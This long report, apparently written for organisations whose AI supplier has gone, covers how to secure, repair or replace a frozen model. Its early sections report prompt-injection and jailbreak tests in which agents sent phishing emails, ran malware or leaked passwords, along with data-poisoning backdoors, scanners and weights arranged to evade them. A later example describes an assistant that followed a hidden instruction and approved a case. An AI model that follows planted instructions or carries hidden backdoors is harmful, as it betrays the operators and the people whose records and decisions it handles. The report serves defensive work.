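In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Its testers gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions where the agents would encounter them. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents using the leading American models. Some of the agents that followed them sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away passwords. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

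CAISI is not a neutral judge, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary greeted these results by declaring that "American AI dominates". However, it later gave another Chinese model a better report. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, much as an operator without a supplier would have to. It hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, using the best of 31 publicly known attacks for each scenario. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

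CAISI then used a program that searches for new attacks suited to a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. Passing the 31 public attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist new ones. The American models also had their suppliers' filters switched on, which may explain part of their advantage. Operators of open-weight models have no such filters unless they add them.

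GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported a similar result for Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. CAISI adds that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist cleverly worded prompts. An operator's own administrators are therefore a possible threat too.

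Unwanted behaviour may also be more common in one language than in another. CAISI found that answers from Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of a set of Chinese Communist Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese, and 7 percent when they were in English. An auditor who tested only in English would have missed most of this.

### How little it takes to plant a backdoor

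Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, where an attacker can publish or alter pages. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the common assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute.

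Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

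For the largest models, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. If the other documents were about the same length, roughly one in 620,000 was poisoned. An auditor who had all the training data and read 1,000 documents at random would have about a 0.16 percent chance of finding a poisoned one.

In another experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and it usually refused when testers used a similar phrase, so an auditor could try something very close to the trigger and see no sign of the flaw.

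These models are small by today's standards, and producing gibberish is much cruder than, say, quietly approving one company's invoices. The experiments show how little effort an attacker would need to plant a backdoor, but nobody knows how many of the models in use contain one.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

In February 2026 Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* described a scanner for open-weight models. The scanner relies on the fact that models memorise some of their training examples, including poisoned ones. It has the model generate text freely, picks out recurring phrases, and checks which of them cause suspicious changes in the model's output and internal calculations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and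 none of 13 clean models. It did less well on six models backdoored to write insecure code, finding a working trigger in most but not all of them.

The scanner needs the weights, so it can't examine a hosted model. It also doesn't repair models. AI News notes that an operator's main option when a model fails the scan is to discard it.

Other backdoors leave fewer traces. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the first step of Microsoft's method on a model whose backdoor was triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. If that is the true rate, a second batch of 512 would have a more than one-in-three chance of containing no trace of it.

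An attacker who knows how a scanner works can prepare a model to evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scan that reads a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. The scan identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but it failed on all 16 models whose weights the attacker had arranged to defeat it. Khilar confirmed in eight of those 16 that arranging the weights this way had not weakened the backdoor.

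Even after finding a trigger, an operator may not be able to remove the backdoor. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models in which a trigger changes the language of the reply. The components that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally handle language, so removing them could damage ordinary answers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal patterns that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the model's response. Suppressing certain other patterns did stop the triggered behaviour.

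No scan can prove that a model has no backdoor. A clean result is reassuring only to the extent that the scan would have caught the backdoor the operator is worried about. Suppose 1 in 100 models from some source has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 36 in 41 of them without false alarms. After a clean scan, the chance that the model has a backdoor falls to about 1 in 800. If the attacker built the backdoor to defeat that scanner, the chance is still 1 in 100, because models pass whether or not they have the backdoor. A backdoor scan also doesn't measure vulnerability to jailbreaks or prompt injection, which work without tampering with the model.

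### Why an unpatched system grows more exposed

A frozen model keeps the same weaknesses while more people learn about them. Nine days after GLM-5.2's release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. Attackers can also download an open-weight model and practise on their own copy, so their attempts don't appear in the operator's logs. A closed model in a secured system is harder to practise on, unless somebody leaks the weights.

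Attackers may be able to hijack a frozen model without studying it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. When researchers tried the successful attacks on other models, the ones that had beaten more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. As suppliers make new models more robust, a frozen model becomes one of the weaker ones, so attacks developed against new models will often work on it. An operator should therefore try newly published attacks on its own copy rather than rely on the tests the model passed when the supplier left.

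The software around the model has flaws too, and AI has made them much faster to find. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai used its newer model, GLM-5.3, to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. noze's *GLM-5.3* reported that only 53 of these were public on 18 August 2026. Keeping the rest secret gives programmers time to write fixes. But each published fix shows attackers where to look in older versions, including any that an operator has frozen.

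The PHP emergency of October 2026 showed how little time operators can have to contain a flaw. On 21 October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites, released urgent fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Together, the flaws let an attacker take over a server without a password. Researchers at the security company Wiz said AI had made it substantially easier to turn a decade-old bug into a working attack (quoted in Cross, 2026, *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*). Security companies saw attempts to use the flaws before the fixes came out, according to Arghire (2026, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). Many organisations took their websites offline as a precaution, so an offline site had not necessarily been hacked (Popular AI, 2026,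 *PHP2Shell*).

An operator whose AI supplier has gone can still install fixes from PHP's maintainers, but may be unable to if the supplier sealed the vulnerable component inside a package that the operator can't alter. Updating only the visible program may not help. Cross reports that updates to WordPress, a popular program for building websites, did not fix the flaws in the PHP underneath.

Patching in a hurry risks causing outages. In November 2026 a series of outages hit American banks, communications and air traffic. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports that officials found no evidence of cyberattacks and that several lawmakers blamed the rush to fix flaws found by AI. The link is clearest for the National Security Agency, whose network went down because of work to patch PHP, according to the director of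 national intelligence and other sources cited in CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The director also said that the outages were unrelated to one another. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, accepted that faster patching could cause more outages but still called it vital.

An operator without a supplier has nobody to call if a patch breaks the system, so it should first try each patch on a spare server, rerun its saved test cases, and keep the old version ready to restore. During testing, it can disconnect the vulnerable machine if staff can manage without it for a day or two.

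### Measures that leave the weights alone

An operator that hosts a model itself has to rebuild the supplier's refusal filter, request logs, rate limits and abuse team, according to trackr.live's *GLM-5.2 Is Frontier-Adjacent and Open-Weight. Your Sandbox Config Is the Control Now*. The operator can also limit what the model can do, so that a successful attack does less damage. In *DeepSeek Agent Security Risks*, the security company Adversa AI rated DeepSeek's chat service highly vulnerable to malicious input but judged the likely damage small, because the service couldn't run programs by itself.

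Narrower permissions limit the harm a hijacked model can do, because it can't leak a record that its account can't open. It is safest to give the model only the access that the current user needs for the current task. This takes work to set up, and staff can no longer ask questions that span many cases. Permissions also tend to grow, because people add access for a project and forget to remove it. Administrators should check combinations of permissions as well as single ones. A model that reads outsiders' documents, sees confidential records and can send messages could be hijacked into leaking those records, and removing any one of the three abilities closes that route.

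Isolating the servers from other networks blocks remote attackers and stops the model from sending data out, but staff then have to bring in every update and document by hand. Those documents can still contain malicious instructions or a backdoor's trigger, and a model that responds to either can mislead the person reading its answer. Isolation also fails when somebody adds a temporary connection, for example to let a contractor fix a printer, and leaves it in place.

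Filters check what goes into the model or what comes out. An input filter that looks for known attacks becomes outdated, as the model does, unless someone keeps updating it. It also blocks some honest requests, and attackers can reword theirs until one gets through. Output filters can be much harder to get past when the correct output has a fixed form. The labour ministry's post-sorting model should produce only one of 40 category codes, so a few lines of ordinary code can reject everything else. An attacker could still get a letter into the wrong category, but couldn't make the model do anything more. A model that writes free text doesn't allow such a strict check.

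Human approval suits actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying money or deleting records. It works better if the system asks for it rarely. At two minutes each, 200 approvals a day take one person nearly a full working day, and people who approve that many harmless requests stop reading them closely. Approval also works better if the system shows the action itself, such as the account number and the amount, rather than the model's description of it, because a hijacked model might describe the payment falsely.

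Logs let the operator see what happened and how far the damage spread, though logging alone prevents nothing. When researchers publish a new weakness, the operator can search old logs to see whether anyone has already exploited it. The logs have to record what the model read and did, and the account the model runs under must be unable to change them. They will contain personal data, so they need protection. Logging usually fails because nobody looks at the logs. One cheap alarm is a fake record that no employee has reason to open, set to warn the security team whenever a person or program opens it.

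Removing a function is the most reliable of these measures, because an attacker can't misuse a function that no longer exists, but the operator loses its benefits. Programmers have to remove the model's connection to the function, because hiding the function from the menu may still leave the model able to use it. Staff who miss the function may find a substitute, such as pasting confidential files into a public chatbot.

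### A document assistant with a known weakness

An imaginary city planning office uses an assistant built on a closed model whose supplier has since gone bankrupt. Builders and residents send in 300 documents a day. The assistant summarises them, searches the archive, emails applicants and updates the status of each case. Researchers then report that the model often follows instructions hidden in documents. The office tests this by hiding 100 harmless instructions of its own in documents, and the assistant follows 40 of them.

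The office's first idea is an input filter. It catches nine-tenths of the test documents, which leaves an attacker with a 4 percent chance of success per document. An attacker who sends 20 documents therefore has a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The filter also stops 2 percent of legitimate documents, or six a day, and staff spend about an hour a day checking them. The office keeps the filter but decides not to rely on it, and reviews the assistant's functions one at a time.

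| Function | What an attacker could do with it | What the office changes | What staff lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending emails | Send confidential records to an outsider | Removes it; officers read each draft and send it themselves | A few minutes per email |
| Searching the archive | Collect records from other cases | Limits the search to the open case | Quick comparison with past decisions |
| Updating case status | Mark an application as approved | Removes it; officers enter the status | A minute per case |
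| Summarising a whole case | Leave a neighbour's objection out of the summary | Has the assistant summarise each document separately, starting afresh each time | The overall summary, which officers now write |

When the assistant read all the documents in a case together, an instruction hidden by a builder could affect what it wrote about the neighbours' letters. It now summarises each document separately, so the instruction can distort only the summary of the builder's own document. Because that summary can still be wrong, officers check the height and position of each building against the original drawings before they decide a case.

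Drafts can still contain private details from the open case, such as an objector's telephone number, so the office adds a simple output filter that blocks telephone numbers and home addresses in emails to applicants. The office also disconnects the assistant's servers from the internet, so documents reach them only through the office's upload system.

The engineers then send their 100 test documents through the altered system with the input filter switched off. The assistant still follows the instructions in about 40 of them, but it can no longer send an email, open another case or change a status. Finally, they search the past year's documents for hidden instructions and find one from four months earlier, which the assistant had followed by marking a garage extension as approved. An officer had noticed the wrong status the next morning, assumed a colleague had made a typing error, and corrected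 it.

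## Repairing or rebuilding the model without the supplier

The imaginary planning office limited what its assistant could do, but the model still followed hidden instructions. An operator that needs to improve the model itself has five options, and each requires more than the one above it in this table.

| Option | What it requires | What it can repair | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply current documents | The documents and a search program | Outdated facts and rules | Poor handling of unfamiliar inputs; weakness to attacks |
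| Fine-tune the old model | Weights the operator can alter, labelled examples, accelerators, skilled staff | New categories, formats and kinds of picture | Most hidden flaws, and it may add others |
| Move to an open-weight model | Accelerators, new integration, full testing | Old knowledge; some known weaknesses | Flaws nobody has found in the new model |
| Distil the old model | Saved answers, or a copy that still runs | The loss of the old model, on common cases | Rare cases; errors copied from the old model |
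| Train from scratch | Trillions of words, thousands of accelerators, a research staff | Ignorance of what went into the model | The new model's own faults |

### Supplying current documents

The cheapest repair is to give the model relevant passages from the operator's documents along with each question. Engineers divide the documents into passages of a few hundred words. A small model converts each passage into a list of numbers, and passages about similar things get similar lists. When someone asks a question, a search program converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists and sends them to the main model with the question. This doesn't require access to the main model's weights, so it works even if the supplier encrypted them.

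A small team can usually build such a system in weeks with free software. The ongoing cost is paying an employee to add new guidance and remove the old.

Choosing a few relevant passages usually works better than giving the model everything. In one test, models had to find several facts scattered through about a million tokens (the word pieces a model reads). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41 percent, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

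The search and the model can each fail. Suppose the search finds the right passage for 90 of 100 test questions, and the model answers 95 percent of those 90 correctly. Then about 86 answers are right, even if the model gets the other 10 wrong. For each wrong answer, staff can check whether the request included the right passage. If it didn't, they need to improve the search or the documents. If it did, the error came from the model, and adding documents won't help.

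Giving the model documents can correct anything somebody can write down, such as a new benefit rate or the name of a new governor, but it can't make an image model recognise tanks in snow. The documents also give attackers another place to hide instructions.

### Fine-tuning the old model

To fine-tune the model, staff collect examples with correct answers and set some aside for testing. A training program runs the model on the rest, measures how far its answers are from the correct ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference.

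Adjusting every weight takes far more memory than running the model, because the program stores several extra numbers for each weight. A common method needs about 16 bytes per weight. A model with 70 billion weights would therefore need 1,120 gigabytes, which takes at least 14 H100 accelerators, whereas two are enough to run it.

Low-rank fine-tuning, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, avoids most of this extra memory. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. The method leaves each chosen matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two small matrices, *B* and *A*:

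*W* becomes *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67,108,864 weights. *B* could have 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and *A* 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Their product is the same size as *W*, so the program can add it to *W*. The program trains only *B* and *A*, which together contain 262,144 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many as *W*. The number 16 is called the rank. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but takes more memory. The operator can keep *B* and *A* in a separate small file and undo the repair by removing it.

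Computing is often the smallest cost of fine-tuning a model. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked problems in 26 minutes, using 16 H100s. That is about seven accelerator-hours, or $21 at an assumed rent of $3 per accelerator-hour. Labelling 1,000 cases at five minutes each takes 83 hours, and testing the result takes even longer.

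Fine-tuning suits faults that staff can show in examples, such as misreading a new form. It is a poor way to add facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that models learned unfamiliar facts slowly and, once they had learned them, made more mistakes about things they had known before. An operator should therefore put a new benefit rate in the document store rather than fine-tune the model on it. Fine-tuning can also help a model resist a known attack, but attackers can look for wording that the examples didn't cover.

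### What fine-tuning can break

A model uses the same weights for different tasks, so repairing one behavior can damage another. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers that was not meant to make them harmful. The share of harmful requests the models answered rose from 0.3 to 16 percent for Meta's Llama 2 and from about 6 to about 32 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models are old, but an operator's frozen model may also be old.

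Bad training examples can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. Ordinary labelling mistakes are much less consistent, so they probably wouldn't have this effect, but someone should still check the examples for a repeated fault before training starts.

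The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party say in a joint report that anyone can deliberately strip the safeguards from the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) for a few thousand dollars of computing.

Low-rank fine-tuning reduces the loss of a model's other abilities but does not prevent it. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained models on programming and mathematics. Models trained with the low-rank method usually learned less than those trained by adjusting every weight, but they kept more of their other abilities.

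After each repair, an operator has to compare the new version with the old one case by case, as it would after compressing a model. The comparison should cover tasks the operator didn't mean to change, attacks it has tried before and harmful requests that the old model refused. Even 30 randomly chosen harmful requests would expose damage as large as Llama 2's, since a model that answers 16 percent of such requests has only about a 0.5 percent chance of refusing all 30. Mixing some older examples into the training data makes forgetting less likely.

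### Moving to an open-weight model

An operator that has lost its model's weights, or can't alter them, may do better with a new model. Engineers download an open-weight model, compare the files with the publisher's checksums, read the licence and scan the model for backdoors, although a clean scan proves little. They then rewrite the prompts, reconnect the records and programs that the old model used, rebuild the filters and test the new model on the labelled cases. If the old model still works, staff can give both models the same requests for a few weeks and examine every case where the outputs differ.

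The download may take hours, but the House committees say replacing a model already built into products can take months. Formal approval may take longer than the engineering. The estimate for the Pentagon's recertification is 12 to 18 months.

Developers report more trouble with running open models than with the models' performance. In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla published, 17 percent named performance as a challenge, compared with 27 percent for infrastructure costs, 24 percent for maintenance and updates, 23 percent for deployment and 22 percent for the lack of specialised support. Apart from the cost of the machines, these are largely jobs that a supplier does for its customers. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, so it has an interest in finding that the models are good enough, but the survey still gives an operator a realistic list of what to staff.

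The strongest open-weight models are also very large. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of Moonshot's announcements. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1,390 gigabytes, and holding them in memory requires at least 18 H100s. At two bytes per parameter, it would require 70, more than the 64 accelerators in the earlier example of an operator with eight servers.

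Smaller operators can choose a weaker model. Mozilla compared models on a general index and found that the best one that runs on a single server scored ten points below the leader, while the best one that runs on a single accelerator scored 23 points below. Operators can also wait for small models to improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best AI within a year.

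### How far open models trail closed ones

At the start of December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used one index to measure how many days it trailed closed models. Kimi scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had come out two days before and was 177 days behind.

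Other measurements give anything from two months to ten.

| Measurement | Open-weight models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | About 6 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | The most capable ones, on average | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, cybersecurity only | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |

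Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or the questions may be in its training data by accident.

CAISI (2026) saw the same pattern in DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of them private and all chosen before CAISI saw any results, it matched a model released eight months earlier. It scored 96 or 97 percent on three mathematics contests, close to the best American model. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 percent, compared with 78 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

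CAISI also scored all the models on one scale, much as examiners rate students who have answered different questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, and every extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. On a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. On a much easier task, the gap might be too small to notice.

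Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are uneven too. On a test of command-line work, it scored 65.7 percent, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. On a test of rebuilding whole programs, it scored 31.5 percent, less than half of a closed model's 65.0. An operator whose task resembles the first test would lose almost nothing by switching, but operators can't learn from the average gap which test their task resembles. They need their own labelled cases to find out.

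These lags compare open models with the newest closed ones, but an operator without a supplier has an older model. Suppose the operator has the best closed model of December 2025. A year later, the best open model would be better overall, even if open models were ten months behind the newest closed ones. The case for replacing a frozen model therefore grows stronger over time, as long as developers keep releasing better open models.

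### Exchanging one foreign supplier for another

Most of the best open-weight models come from China. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, reported the same month that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

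A model released by an American organisation may be built on a Chinese one. Hugging Face examined large open models that American organisations released between January and July 2026. Most of those above 100 billion parameters were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling were among the exceptions.

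When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, companies that wanted uninterrupted service took an interest in Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to 华尔街见闻's *刚刚OpenRouter发布2026最值得关注的“开源F4”* (2026). GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it with hardly any conditions. Beijing can't switch off a copy running in Frankfurt, so a downloaded Chinese model is safer from withdrawal than a hosted American one.

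Beijing can still stop the next version from being released abroad, though. In July 2026 Chinese officials discussed limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The companies' own reasons for publishing weights may not last either. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing power. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so it can spread further than Moonshot's computers allow. A company with enough computing power would have less to gain from publishing its weights.

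Licences are getting stricter. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Operators should save the licence with the weights, because they may later have to prove which terms applied on the day of the download.

The operator's own government may also object to a Chinese model. The House committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The committees are arguing for more American alternatives, but the comparison still gives American operators a reason for caution, because a hospital that replaces a withdrawn model with a Chinese one might have to replace that one too.

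Keeping two tested models from different countries reduces this risk. Amazon's Ergo makes that easier than it was in the summer, but it means using a model about three months further behind.

### Distilling the old model

Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. The operator collects requests paired with the old model's answers, removes the pairs with bad answers, and fine-tunes an open-weight model on the rest. An operator that has the old model's weights and can still run them can also ask it new questions, if the contract allows. An operator that had only hosted access has to use the answers it saved.

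A distilled model can perform nearly as well as its teacher when the teacher is available and its owner helps. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its large R1 model. On a difficult mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8 percent. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6, one with 7 billion scored 55.5, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. Another 32-billion-parameter model, trained by trial and error without R1's examples, scored only 47.0. Imitating R1 worked better and took much less computing power, but it depended on a strong teacher.

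An imitator can also seem more capable than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the best imitator's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the imitators hardly improved on tests of knowledge and reasoning that their training examples didn't cover. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without its accuracy. This doesn't conflict with DeepSeek's result, because DeepSeek's researchers started with stronger models and used far more examples, many with step-by-step reasoning.

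An operator's saved answers cover only the cases the operator happened to receive. If a ministry saved 100,000 letters about benefits and only 30 concerned a rare disability allowance, a new model trained on them would learn little about that allowance, even if the old one handled it well. The ministry could no longer use the old model to generate more examples.

The new model also copies the old one's mistakes. If the old model always confused two benefits, the new one learns to confuse them from the saved answers. Staff can avoid much of this by training on the letters that clerks corrected and sent instead of the model's drafts. This is often a better use of the archive than distillation, because the operator wants correct letters rather than a faithful copy of the old model.

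Checking the training examples may not reveal every trait they pass on. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those lists, which never mentioned owls. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60 percent of its answers, up from 12 percent before the training. The effect appeared when both models started from the same or nearly the same weights, so an operator reduces this risk by choosing a new model from a different family.

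A distilled model, like a copied turbine blade, doesn't reveal how the maker produced the original. It may also match the original only on the inputs somebody tested, just as an engine built to match another's thrust at 20 throttle settings may behave differently at other settings. But a distilled model doesn't always have to match the original as reliably as a copied aircraft engine would. One that drafts letters as well as its predecessor nine times in ten might still be useful to clerks who check them.

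### What contracts and law allow

The supplier's terms may still apply after it withdraws. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms forbid customers from using outputs to develop competing models, while DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation. A ministry's letter-sorting program is unlikely to count as competing with OpenAI or Anthropic, but the wording differs between suppliers and over time, and a company that buys a bankrupt supplier may interpret it more strictly. The safest course is to get written permission while the supplier still wants the contract.

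Copyright helps suppliers less. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that machine-written text isn't protected without enough human creative control, so an American supplier would probably have to rely on its contract. The operator also has to consider the people in its archive, because letters about benefits contain personal data and an operator allowed to answer a letter isn't automatically allowed to train a model on it.

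Distillation has become a dispute between governments as well. The House committees say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American models, and conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on this. It is hard to tell how much, because the same companies also publish their own research. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of a crackdown on distillation. Operators that rely on regular releases of better Chinese models would then wait longer for each one.

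### Training from scratch

To train a model from scratch, a team collects and cleans a huge amount of text. It trains new weights to predict that text, then trains the model further to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse harmful requests. The team has to test its methods on small models before the main run, because a mistake in that run can waste weeks.

A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of training text. Apertus, a Swiss national model, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 4.4 million hours. At $3 an hour, the computing would cost about $13 million. The run would take about six and a half weeks on 4,000 accelerators, or nearly eight years on the 64 in the earlier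 example.

This covers only the final training run. DeepSeek put the computing cost of that run for its V3 model at $5.6 million and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. Larger models cost far more. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about ten times as many as Apertus.

Computing power alone doesn't produce a good model. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than the estimate for Apertus, yet Kimi K2.5 is much stronger. Moonshot's researchers had better methods and a more efficient design. An operator that loses its supplier can rent accelerators within weeks, but hiring such a team takes longer.

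Unlike the cheaper options, training from scratch lets the owner know what went into the model. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the formal definition of open-source AI requires. This knowledge is almost never worth the cost for a single ministry or bank, but it might be for a whole country.

### National model programmes

Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025 with its weights, training data and training code. No foreign company or government decides whether they release another version, and another team could in principle retrain the model if they stopped. Researchers anywhere can also study how the data shaped its behaviour.

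Such programmes have uses beyond security. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in northern New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. A large supplier has little reason to fix errors in a language that brings it no customers, even while its service is running normally.

The June 2026 export order strengthened the case for countries to develop their own AI. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, called the order an "effective advertisement" for doing so and pointed out that it set a precedent any later administration could use against any company.

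The main objection to a national model is that it may be worse than one the country could download for free. Apertus was well behind the best models when it came out, and officials who need a capable assistant may keep using a foreign one. A national model would also become outdated, so the country has to pay for new versions every year or two. The country would still import its accelerators. The United States and China hold 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI figures that Nolan cites.

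Some of the loudest supporters of "sovereign AI" sell what they recommend. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, told Nolan that renting AI from abroad is a national security risk and that governments should "back champions" instead of spreading their money. Cohere would be an obvious candidate. Nvidia sells chips to countries that want their own data centres. Their commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and the June order did what Gomez had warned about. But a government should ask exactly what it would control after paying, because "sovereign AI" can mean anything from keeping data in the country to training a leading model at home.

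A cheaper programme would leave most training to others. A national team could keep copies of the best open-weight models, test each new one in the country's own languages, fine-tune it for public services and run it on publicly owned machines. This would cost a fraction of what it takes to build a competitive model, and it would train the engineers whom every other repair depends on. If foreign companies stopped publishing weights, the programme would fail slowly, because the team could keep adapting the last good model as it aged. A country that fears this could also fund a modest training effort to maintain the skill of training models.

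Gomez argues that most countries can't own every part of an AI system and should share the work with allies. Canada and Germany formed a technology alliance in early 2026, and in April Cohere announced a deal to buy Aleph Alpha, Germany's best-known developer of language models. The combined company, valued at around $20 billion, would keep Cohere's name and chief executive. A German ministry that had chosen Aleph Alpha because it was German would then depend on a company with a Canadian chief executive, and would need to check whether its contract still guaranteed it the weights.

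## Deciding whether to continue, restrict or shut down

Rebuilding a model can take months. In the meantime, the operator has to decide whether to continue using the old model as before, restrict it to safer uses, or shut it down.

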